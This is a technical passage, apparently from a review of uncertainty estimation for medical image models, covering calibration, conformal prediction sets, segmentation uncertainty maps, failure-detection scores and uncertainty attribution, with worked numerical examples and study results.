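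Temperature scaling can improve the confidence estimates, but it doesn't change the model's answers. With two classes, it also keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so a review queue sorted by confidence doesn't change. With three or more classes, the order can change. For example, before scaling, a cell with scores of 2, 1 and −10 has a confidence of 73%, lower than the 79% for a cell with scores of 2, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 2, the first cell has the higher confidence, at 62% compared with 58%.

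Albzour and Lam warn that calibrating each network in an ensemble separately before averaging may change the ensemble's answers. Scaling the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by a single temperature avoids this. In their earlier work on cervical cells, temperature scaling cut the ECE by 85 to 95% for every type of network and ensemble size they tried.

More flexible corrections can fit more complicated patterns of errors, but they need more data. Guo and colleagues replaced the single temperature with a matrix of numbers. On photographs in 100 classes, this raised one network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that two flexible methods, isotonic regression and splines, did best on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on four medical datasets.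 A hospital with a few hundred labelled images should probably start with temperature scaling.

### How well calibrated are current networks?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and that larger networks tended to be more overconfident. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still describes overconfidence as the common case and a temperature above 1 as the typical remedy. But many newer networks are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, a newer design, was more accurate on ImageNet than the older Vision Transformer but had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 3.8%, because it was underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced these to 1.6% and 2.1%. The researchers suggest that the design, the large training datasets or the training methods may cause the underconfidence, but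 they did not test which.

The ImageNet results did not fully carry over to medical images. After further training on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, the convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining small local patterns, were consistently better calibrated than the transformers, which process it as a sequence of patches. Calibration corrections worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ImageNet but less well on the other three image types.

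Medical networks can also be underconfident. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) trained its networks with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class below 100%. All the fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68, so the correction raised confidence. It reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs, in one case from 0.062 to 0.031, but left the Brier score on the test images unchanged or slightly worse. The networks were 98–99% accurate on the images used to fit the temperature. The test images were harder, and a temperature fitted on easy cases will make a network too confident on difficult ones.

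Foundation models are large networks that engineers train on huge, varied datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight of them on small image tiles, mostly of tissue under the microscope, by training a simple classifier on each model's internal features. Of 288 combinations of model, dataset and amount of training data, 252 were underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.465 to 0.020 in one combination but did not reduce it in 49 others. Koyun attributes much of the underconfidence to a setting that kept the classifier's weights small. A hospital that built its classifier differently could get different calibration from the same foundation model.

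Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, also vary in calibration. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,638 experiments on eye photographs, tissue images and chest X-rays. Models trained on medical material were generally better calibrated than general ones, but one medical model, MedCLIP, was poorly calibrated on chest X-rays. No correction was reliable on both familiar data and data from elsewhere. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of medical models that answer questions about images, and reports that the measurements consistently show overconfidence.

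Given these results, an engineer can't assume that a new network is overconfident, and correcting underconfidence can also be dangerous. If a network gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 90 of them are right, calibration should raise the confidence to 90%, including for the 10 wrong answers. If a hospital refers every answer below 85% to a doctor, the doctor would see all 10 errors before the correction and none after it. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports a related effect from fitting temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applying them to another. The ECE only sometimes improved, while confidence on wrong predictions rose systematically. Engineers therefore have to reset any review threshold after recalibration.

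### When good average calibration misleads

A low ECE can result from the choice of bins. Suppose the 90–100% bin contains 50 predictions at 91%, all of them right, and 50 at 99%, of which 45 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 95% gives a gap of 9 percentage points in each half.

Narrower bins have the opposite problem, because each contains fewer cases. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions at 80%, the accuracy in that bin will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, just by chance. Small test sets therefore tend to make ECE too high. Bins with equal numbers of predictions help, and *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports a score based on them alongside ECE. The paper also warns that ECE can be inadequate for severely overconfident models. If a model gives nearly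 every answer a confidence close to 100%, nearly all the answers fall in one bin, and ECE roughly equals the error rate.

An average can also hide a group of cases where calibration is poor. Liu and Hassanpour (2026), in *SCALE*, tested eight image models on colorectal polyps that seven pathologists had each labelled. The models' ECE was between 0.022 and 0.045 over all the images, but between 0.111 and 0.310 on those where the pathologists split four to three. Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE on these images only from 0.191 to 0.175.

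Part of that difference is probably due to chance. The group had only 164 images, or about 11 for each of the 15 bins. Such a small sample could account for much of the lowest figure but hardly for 0.310. To improve calibration, Liu and Hassanpour blended the features of clear examples from the two classes and trained the classifier to be less sure about the blends. This reduced the average ECE on the disputed images to 0.135. Training with the pathologists' votes reduced it to 0.123, but few hospitals have seven opinions on each image.

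A change in how common the disease is can ruin calibration even if the cells themselves look the same as before. Suppose a network gives 80% for "abnormal" to cells with a certain appearance, which 40% of abnormal cells and 10% of normal cells have:

| Setting | Abnormal cells with this appearance | Normal cells with this appearance | Share that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set (1,000 abnormal, 1,000 normal) | 400 | 100 | 80% |
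| Screening laboratory (100 abnormal, 1,900 normal) | 40 | 190 | 17% |

The 80% is accurate in the calibration set and badly wrong in the laboratory. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because with two classes it can only move a probability towards or away from 50%, not across it. If the laboratory knows its own disease rate, it can correct the odds instead:

new odds = old odds × (new disease odds / old disease odds).

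The old odds are 80 to 20, or 4. The disease odds fall from 1 to 0.053 (100/1,900). The new odds are therefore 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, a probability of 17%.

A network can be well calibrated because it hardly distinguishes between cases. In Koyun's tests, a classifier built on CLIP, a general-purpose model, and trained with 1% of the labels assigned 92% of breast tissue images to just one of seven classes. It was the worst of the eight classifiers at telling the classes apart, but it had the lowest ECE after temperature scaling, which Koyun says is because it "commits to almost nothing".

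### Building a prediction set

Instead of one answer with a confidence, a display can show a prediction set, which engineers usually build by conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the network did not train on, and choose an error rate α, the share of sets that may miss the true answer.
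2. Give each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every class for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the set keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A cell with probabilities of 0.50 for normal, 0.35 for mildly abnormal and 0.15 for severely abnormal gets a set containing normal and mildly abnormal. A cell with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a set containing only normal.

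The guarantee holds if the new case and the 19 calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90%. When it is, it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores, so the set contains the true class. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument.

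This argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or calibrated. A poor network gets the same guarantee, but it needs larger sets to meet it. The argument also implies that the method needs at least 9 cases for an error rate of 10%, and at least 99 for 1%. With only 8 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position would be 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The only set certain to meet the guarantee would then be the one containing every class.

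The simple score can produce an empty set when the network is very uncertain. For example, if four classes each have a probability of 0.25 and the cutoff is 0.3, no class is included. A display needs a rule for empty sets, such as sending the case to a person. Adaptive prediction sets avoid the problem by adding classes from the most likely down until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the cell with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 would get all three classes, because the top two add up to only 0.85. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simple score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to miss the true class too often in difficult groups, which the adaptive version is meant to prevent.

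The method works for measurements too. If a network predicts a value and its standard deviation σ, the score can be the size of the error divided by σ. If the 18th smallest score is 2.1, a tumour with a predicted diameter of 24 mm and a σ of 2 mm gets an interval of 24 ± 4.2 mm.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. But a hospital has only one calibration set, which may by chance give lower coverage. With 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting prediction sets will contain the true answer less than 80% of the time in the long run. With 1,000 cases, long-run coverage will typically be within about one percentage point of 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) likewise warns that coverage in a real deployment can fall below the stated level.

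The guarantee also doesn't apply to a particular patient. Hullman and colleagues found papers that wrongly describe prediction sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. A doctor looking at the set for one blurred slide can't conclude that it has a 90% chance of containing the diagnosis. No method will remove this limitation entirely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs that, for measurements, any method that guarantees coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data must produce intervals that are infinitely long on average.

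Prediction sets can meet a coverage guarantee overall while covering some groups of patients far less often. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give a hypothetical example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for the white patients and 62% for the black patients would still meet a 90% guarantee. They found the same problem in a real collection of skin lesions with seven diagnoses. Even with an adaptive score, the sets met the overall guarantee but covered ordinary moles too often and every other diagnosis, including melanoma, too rarely.

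The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue slides from three hospitals, and coverage fell below the promised level on slides from two others. Coverage also fell short when they kept the same hospitals but changed the proportion of tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the promised coverage there. If only the disease rate has changed, and the new rate is known, they suggest resampling or reweighting the calibration cases to match.

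Prediction sets are less useful when there are few possible answers. With only "benign" and "malignant" to choose from, a set that contains both says nothing about the diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90% coverage:

| | Correct single answer | Both answers | Wrong single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| System 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% |

In the second system, every one-member set is wrong. This case is extreme, and in practice one-member sets are usually more accurate than average. But the guarantee does not ensure this, so a hospital should not let the network decide alone just because the set has one member. The hospital needs a threshold that has been tested for deciding when the network can do so.

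### Covering every class, and what it costs

The most direct repair is to calculate a separate threshold for each class from the calibration cases of that class. This guarantees 90% coverage for melanoma as well as for moles, but it can make the sets enormous. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured the cost on photographs of 1,081 plant species, many of them rare:

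| Method | Average set size | Species covered less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 |

The sets of 780 species are so large mainly because a species needs at least nine calibration photographs to have a usable threshold of its own. Any species with fewer has to be included in every set. A hospital would have the same problem with a rare disease, although its sets could contain at most seven diagnoses, compared with 1,081 species here.

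The compromise in the bottom row divides each probability by how common the species is, so a rare species can enter the set with a lower probability. This keeps the overall 90% guarantee but doesn't guarantee any level of coverage for individual species. Ding and colleagues also tried mixing the common threshold with the separate ones. Giving the separate thresholds a weight of 99% instead of 100% reduced the average set from 780 species to 7.6. The formal guarantee for this mixture drops from 90% to 80%, though the measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

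Similar repairs exist for groups of patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that when predicting the progression of Alzheimer's disease, intervals calibrated on all patients together too rarely contained the true outcome for high-risk groups. An established method that adjusts for group membership restored the coverage, but its intervals were 1.68 times as wide for rare clinical groups. The paper's own method achieved the same coverage with intervals up to about 35% narrower. These methods need to know which groups matter, but *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes one that does not rely on known sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. It also reports that earlier methods, which adapt prediction sets to similar patients, often made the sets much larger and less stable across data splits.

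Every repair that guarantees coverage for a class or group needs labelled cases from it, and Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with such cases should use them to train a better classifier instead. For a dangerous class such as melanoma, it makes sense to hold back at least enough cases to measure coverage, because otherwise nobody would know if the prediction sets were leaving melanoma out.

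## Making an uncertainty map and checking that it marks the errors

A prediction set gives the uncertainty about a single answer, such as one diagnosis. A segmentation network can estimate its uncertainty at every pixel, and colouring these estimates makes an uncertainty map. The map is useful to an oncologist only if it is bright where the network's outline is wrong. Its makers have to test this on scans with known outlines, because a few well-chosen examples can't establish it.

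### From probabilities to colours

At every pixel, the program typically averages the probabilities from several dropout runs or several networks, calculates the entropy of the average and converts that entropy into a colour. Kendall and Gal helped establish this approach in 2017 with *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, which used street scenes. Their maps of aleatoric uncertainty were bright along the edges of objects and on distant objects. In one scene the network failed to outline a footpath, and only the map of epistemic uncertainty was bright there.

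Some maps show the standard deviation of the probabilities instead of the entropy. These three pixels show the difference:

| Probability of "organ" in five runs | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy of the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.97 |

A map of standard deviations would leave the middle pixel dark, even though every run gave all classes equal probability there. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) describes this problem and, for its three-dimensional networks, averages the standard deviation map with an entropy map.

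A display should also use the same colour scale for every patient. If the software stretches each map so that its highest value is always bright red, a scan with a maximum entropy of 0.05 bits looks as alarming as one with a maximum of 1 bit.

### Why borders glow

Most uncertainty maps show a bright ring around each organ, even when the outline is good. If ten experts outline the same blurred kidney and five of them include a certain pixel at its edge, a network trained on outlines like these should give that pixel a probability of 50%, the highest possible uncertainty for two classes. The network is well calibrated there, and its outline may be as good as any of the experts'.

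Pixels at the border are wrong more often, so the glow there isn't strictly a false alarm. *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models* (2025), which trained networks to predict their own errors on brain tumours, found much of the error around the tumour's edge, and the maps were bright there too. But small errors at the border of a large organ usually matter little. If an organ is a sphere with a radius of 20 voxels and the network draws it one voxel too large all round, the Dice score is still 0.93. With a radius of 3 voxels, the same mistake gives a score of 0.59.

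If an uncertainty map shows a ring around every organ, a reviewer can't tell from the rings which outline needs correcting. The map needs to be brighter at serious errors than at ordinary borders.

### Comparing the map with the errors

To test whether an uncertainty map marks the network's errors, an engineer needs held-out scans with expert outlines. The engineer marks every pixel where the network and the expert disagree, then measures how closely this error map matches the uncertainty map.

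Saumya B (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, did this for brain tumours, using a dataset of 3,064 MRI images. The uncertainty at each pixel was the variance of its probability over 50 dropout runs. Across whole images, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between uncertainty and error was between 0.30 and 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rank correlation was only 0.11 to 0.12, but this looks worse than it is. Judging by the network's accuracy, only about 0.6% of the pixels were wrong. If a share p of the pixels is wrong, even a map that ranks every wrong pixel above every right one has a rank correlation of only

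√(3p(1 − p)),

which is 0.13 here.

Along the predicted tumour outlines, both correlations were below 0.05, so the map barely showed which parts of the border were wrong. This may be partly because the map uses variance, which misses pixels where every run gives 50%. Saumya B suggests trying entropy instead.

*GRC-ProbNet* (2026) compared several uncertainty maps of heart scans with the error map and found that entropy matched it better than disagreement between networks did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, total entropy scored 0.521, the part that the paper calls aleatoric scored 0.510, and disagreement scored 0.408. These scores don't establish the paper's conclusion that ambiguity in the data causes most of the errors, because undertrained networks can also produce high entropy without disagreeing.

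An uncertainty map may mark one kind of error better than another. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) tested a network that outlines tumours on whole-body scans. Voxels that the network wrongly marked as tumour had the highest uncertainty. Tumour voxels that it missed were harder to tell from correctly marked ones by their uncertainty. The test left out healthy tissue that the network had labelled correctly. A doctor looking for a missed tumour would have to search through that tissue too, so the test doesn't show that the map would lead her to the tumour.

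### Reducing the map to one score

A hospital may also want to know which scans to check first. To rank them, the software has to reduce each map to a single score, and a simple average over all pixels can put the scans in the wrong order.

Take two images of 100 by 100 pixels. In the failed one, the network has made an error in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. The uncertainty is 0.9 in the patch and 0.01 everywhere else. In the correct one, the network has outlined a large square organ well. The border is two pixels wide and contains 400 pixels with an uncertainty of 0.5, and the uncertainty is again 0.01 elsewhere. The averages are

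failed: (100 × 0.9 + 9,900 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 0.019

correct: (400 × 0.5 + 9,600 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 0.030.

The correct image gets the higher score because its long, harmless border outweighs the small error. Other scores can avoid this:

| Score | Failed image | Correct image | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all pixels | 0.019 | 0.030 | No |
| Highest average in any 10 by 10 window | 0.90 | 0.19 | Yes |
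| Average of pixels above 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Average of the most uncertain 1% | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Average of the most uncertain 4% | 0.23 | 0.50 | No |

The window works because it contains at most 36 border pixels anywhere in the correct image. It reaches that maximum at a corner of the organ.

Each alternative has a weakness. The window has to be about the size of the errors. An average of the most uncertain 4% of pixels depends on how much background the image includes. Cropping the failed image to 50 by 50 pixels around the patch would raise its score from 0.23 to 0.90. An average of the pixels above a threshold can fall when uncertainty rises. If another 100 pixels in the failed image went from 0.01 to 0.45, they would pass the threshold and lower the score from 0.90 to 0.68.

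### Testing whether the score finds failures

The engineer must then check whether failed cases get higher scores than successful ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed case has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose two failed scans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The failed scan has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

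The AUROC requires a cutoff for failure, such as a Dice below 0.7, so a Dice of 0.69 counts the same as a Dice of 0. It also doesn't measure how good the outlines are overall. For these reasons, *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) recommends the kind of measure that Albzour and Lam used to judge ranking, with 1 − Dice in place of the error rate among the cases kept. A system can score well on this measure by ranking its failures correctly or by making fewer of them.

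The benchmark covered brain tumours (in two versions), hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and Covid-19 damage in lungs. Most of the test sets included scans unlike the training data, for example from other hospitals or scanners. Ordering the scans by a single network's average entropy was clearly better than random order on only two of the six datasets, hearts and prostates. Ignoring a strip around each border, or using the least confident window, sometimes improved the results slightly.

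The best method overall measured how well the outlines from five networks agreed, instead of using the entropy map. Each network outlined the organ, and the program averaged the Dice scores for all ten pairs of outlines. A low average meant that the networks disagreed. This score is less sensitive to harmless differences at the organ's border, because two outlines of a large organ that differ by one voxel still have a high Dice. On the kidney and Covid-19 datasets, it improved on the single network's average entropy by more than 0.1, partly because the ensemble produced better outlines. Pairwise Dice with dropout runs was a close second, which is useful for a team that can train only one network.

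The ensemble still had silent failures. In one scan from the kidney dataset, the networks all wrongly outlined masses outside the kidneys and an additional kidney, so no score based on their disagreement could have flagged the mistake.

### No score wins everywhere

In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared more ways of reducing an uncertainty map to a score. Their ten test scenarios included tissue slides, lung nodules, worms under a microscope, crops and street scenes. For each scenario, they tested how well the score identified unfamiliar images and how well it identified badly segmented ones. These are separate tasks because a network may segment an unfamiliar image well.

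The plain average was close to random at picking out unfamiliar images in six of the ten scenarios, and it ranked last at finding failures. It did well in a few cases, such as malignant lung nodules, which were larger than the nodules in the training data and so had more uncertain pixels.

The best score for finding failures adjusts to the size of the object. If the network labels 5% of the image as foreground, the score is the average uncertainty of the most uncertain 5% of pixels. Even this score would rank the two images above in the wrong order if both contained the same organ of 50 by 50 pixels. The score would then be the average of the top 25%, which is 0.046 for the failed image and 0.088 for the correct one.

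Guarino and colleagues suggest combining several scores when a team doesn't know what its failures will look like. They calculated the scores for ordinary images, fitted a statistical distribution to them, and measured how unusual each new image's combination of scores was. This method was reliable across most scenarios, though not the best in every one. It needs a large, representative set of ordinary images, so a hospital with a few dozen scans should probably start with pairwise Dice.

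### Five models and 126 structures

The largest of these tests scored each organ separately instead of each scan. In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) built networks that outline 126 structures, from the liver to single ribs, on CT, MRI and the cone-beam CT scans taken during radiotherapy. One design, 2.5D, uses five neighbouring slices to label the middle one, and the other, 3D, uses blocks of the scan. The researchers trained each design five times on different selections of the data.

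They then tested whether uncertainty could find failed outlines on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from a collection that none of the models had trained on. A structure counted as failed if its Dice was below 0.7. They compared several signals:

- **Entropy:** calculated at each voxel from one model's probabilities.
- **Five-model disagreement:** the share of the five models that did not vote for the most popular label. If three of them vote for "left kidney", the disagreement is 0.4.
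- **2.5D/3D disagreement:** whether the two designs give a voxel different labels.
- **Volume:** the size of the predicted structure, with smaller ones ranked as riskier.

Volume needs no uncertainty estimate, so it shows how much the other signals add. Small structures fail more often, partly because a one-voxel mistake costs them more Dice. For the voxel-based signals, the researchers took the average inside the predicted structure or in a narrow band around its border. These are the AUROCs:

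| Signal | CT, 2.5D | CT, 3D | MRI, 2.5D | MRI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-model disagreement, inside | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Five-model disagreement, border | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2.5D/3D disagreement, inside | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Entropy, inside | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Entropy, border | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Volume | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

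Five-model disagreement was the best signal in all four columns. Entropy clearly beat volume only for the 2.5D network on CT, and for the 3D network it was worse than volume on both kinds of scan. A hospital that displayed the 3D network's entropy could have found more failures by checking the smallest structures first. The signals were also weaker at the border than inside the structure, as one would expect if borders show high uncertainty even around good outlines. The 0.40 for the 3D network on MRI means that failed structures usually had lower entropy at the border than successful ones.

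When Hémon and colleagues compared only structures of similar size, disagreement still had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for volume. This suggests that disagreement was not simply picking out small structures.

Two of their examples show how entropy can miss a failure. On a CT scan, the 3D network labelled part of a large mass as kidney, so its kidney volume was 416 ml instead of 96 ml. On an MRI scan, it found only 26 ml of a 69 ml pancreas. Its entropy stayed low on both organs, but the five models' predictions differed.

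If a reviewer checked the 20% of structures with the most disagreement, she would see 75% of the 2.5D network's failures and 81% of the 3D network's. Checking 30% would raise this to 87% and 88%. These results are good, but a perfect ranking would have put every failure in the top 20%, because failures made up only about 18% and 13% of all structures. The top 20% is also about 5,100 structures in 500 scans, or about ten per scan. The reviewer might still have to open nearly every scan, so she would save less than 80% of her time.

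The five models also made the outlines better. Averaging their probabilities raised the mean Dice on these scans:

| Scans | Network | One model | Five models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.5D | 0.799 | 0.816 |
| CT | 3D | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| MRI | 2.5D | 0.758 | 0.780 |
| MRI | 3D | 0.778 | 0.795 |

This makes the model more robust, whether or not a map is used. The increase in processing time is moderate, from 8 to 33 seconds for a whole-body CT with the 2.5D network and from 15 to 55 seconds with the 3D one.

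A hospital may not get both benefits in full, however. The test appears to have counted the failures of a single model on each scan. Averaging should correct some of the outlines on which one model differs from the other four, which are the failures that disagreement detects most easily. Most of the models will more often share the failures that remain. A hospital that uses the averaged outlines should therefore repeat the test on them.

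Hémon and colleagues suspect that some reference outlines came from another program, so some apparent failures may be errors in those outlines. They tested failure detection on diagnostic scans, but not on cone-beam CT, where the images are noisier.

### When entropy works

Entropy did better than disagreement in a smaller study of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, reversing the result in *IMPACT-Seg*. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, combined three existing programs. Two are neural networks, and one compares the scan with a library of brains that experts have outlined. The researchers averaged the programs' probabilities and tested the result on 59 patients: 30 from an Alzheimer's research collection, 21 from a dementia clinic and 8 with epilepsy.

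The researchers counted an outline as failed if its Dice score was below 0.82. For each group of patients, they used 30% of the outlines to choose a cutoff for the uncertainty score and the other 70% to test it. Entropy caught 91.7% of the failures, and 44.2% of the outlines it flagged had failed. Variance and mutual information, which measure disagreement between the programs, each caught 83%, and about 35% of their flags were correct. When the researchers instead defined failure by the distance between the borders, entropy caught 88.9% of failures, while the other two measures each caught 55.6%.

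The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they calculated entropy differently. Hémon and colleagues used the probabilities of one network, while Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues used the average of three programs, so their entropy also rises when the programs disagree. *GRC-ProbNet* also found total entropy better than disagreement alone. A display that can draw on several networks should therefore test both their disagreement and the entropy of their average, and use the better one. Either is likely to mark errors better than the entropy of one network.

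To catch most of the failures, entropy had to flag up to 35% of the outlines for review. The researchers estimate that in 100 scans, a clinician would check 35 outlines and find about 15 real failures and 20 false alarms. These rates are uncertain because the test used only about 80 hippocampi, and only about 11 of them came from patients with epilepsy.

Some flags may be due to a bad scan rather than a bad outline. In a separate test, volunteers nodded their heads during some of their scans. Uncertainty was higher on scans that radiologists rated unusable than on those they rated medium, but did not differ significantly between medium and good scans.

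### Organs that the network misses

Averaging the uncertainty inside a predicted structure gives no score when the network misses an organ completely, because there are no voxels to average. The organ then never appears on the review list. This happened to 75 structures with the 2.5D network in *IMPACT-Seg* and to 88 with the 3D network. Hémon and colleagues left them out of the AUROCs but counted them as unflagged failures in the review figures. They are only 2–3% of all failures, but a dose plan that ignores an organ could do more harm than one based on a slightly wrong outline.

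Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues' scoring method would catch some of these cases. They averaged the uncertainty over every voxel that any of the three programs had labelled as hippocampus, plus a margin of one voxel. If only one program finds the organ, there is still a region to score, and the disagreement there is high, but an organ that all three miss gets no score.

For organs, a checklist can cover that gap. Software can compare the outlines with a list of the organs that the scanned region should contain, and warn the reviewer if an abdominal scan has no outline for the pancreas. The list has to account for past surgery, such as the removal of a kidney. No such list exists for tumours, because a patient may have any number of them. If every network labels a small tumour as healthy tissue, the map is dark there, and a doctor will find the tumour only by examining the scan itself.

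## Tracing what makes the model uncertain

Unlike a segmentation network, a network that classifies a whole image or predicts a number from a table gives only one uncertainty estimate per input. If a network classifies a cell from a Pap smear with 62% confidence, the cytopathologist can't tell from that figure whether the doubt comes from the nucleus, an overlapping cell or a speck of dust. Uncertainty attribution tries to find the source by giving each part of the input a share of the estimate.

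She could then examine the doubtful part first, ask for a new slide, or ignore the doubt if only dust caused it. Developers can use the same information to find kinds of patient rare in the training data. It may also reveal bias. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2023) points out that a feature such as minority status may affect only the uncertainty, so an explanation of the prediction would then not show it.

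### Explaining the variance instead of the prediction

Standard attribution methods divide a network's output among the input features. If the network has a separate output for its variance, an engineer can apply the same methods to that output. Iversen and colleagues did this and also showed how to add a variance output to an already trained network by attaching a few new weights to its last layer and training it a little longer.

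Suppose a network predicts the diameter of a tumour at surgery from two entries in a table: the diameter on the scan, and whether the patient moved during the scan (1 for yes, 0 for no). It has learned these formulas:

predicted diameter = scan diameter

variance = 4 + 12 × movement.

The explanation compares each patient with a reference patient, who here has a 20 mm tumour and kept still. For a patient with a 30 mm tumour who moved, it looks like this:

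| Output | Reference patient | This patient | Due to scan diameter | Due to movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted diameter (mm) | 20 | 30 | +10 | 0 |
| Variance (mm²) | 4 | 16 | 0 | +12 |

An explanation of the prediction would include only the scan diameter, while the explanation of the variance includes the movement, which a new scan could fix.

Features often interact, which makes their shares of the variance harder to assign. Suppose movement adds 8 mm² to the variance for a 20 mm tumour but 16 mm² for a 30 mm one. Shapley values, a common attribution method, average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could change. Movement adds 8 mm² if it changes before the diameter and 16 mm² if it changes after, so its share is 12 mm². The diameter adds nothing if it changes first and 8 mm² if it changes second, so its share is 4 mm². The two shares add up to the full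 increase of 16 mm².

To test the method, Iversen and colleagues generated 41,500 rows of data with 75 features, of which 70 determined the value to predict and 5 determined only how noisy that value was. For each case, they counted how many of the five noise features ranked in the top five. With Shapley values, an average of 87% did when the noise followed a simple formula, and 75% did when it followed a complicated one. Random guessing would find about 7%.

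They also checked whether the network used the features that the explanations ranked highest. They disturbed the top three features and measured whether the predicted variance still tracked the squared errors. On the generated data and an aircraft control dataset, the correlation fell by more than 0.14 in all but one case. On a small red wine dataset, it hardly changed.

This method explains only aleatoric uncertainty. A network may give an arbitrary variance to a scan unlike any in its training set, and the method would still produce a clear explanation of it. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists other versions that instead divide up entropy or the width of a prediction interval. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) estimates uncertainty by summing the errors in reconstructing each input feature, so the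 features with the largest errors serve as the explanation.

### Finding the smallest change that would make the network sure

A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input instead of dividing the uncertainty score among the input's features. Antorán and colleagues designed CLUE to find the smallest plausible change that would lead the network to a confident prediction. For a badly written digit, the result may be the same digit with its lower part redrawn.

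The search relies on a second network, a generative model, which compresses an input into a short code z and rebuilds an input x(z) from the code. The program starts with the code of the uncertain input x₀ and adjusts it step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

uncertainty of x(z) + λ × |x(z) − x₀|.

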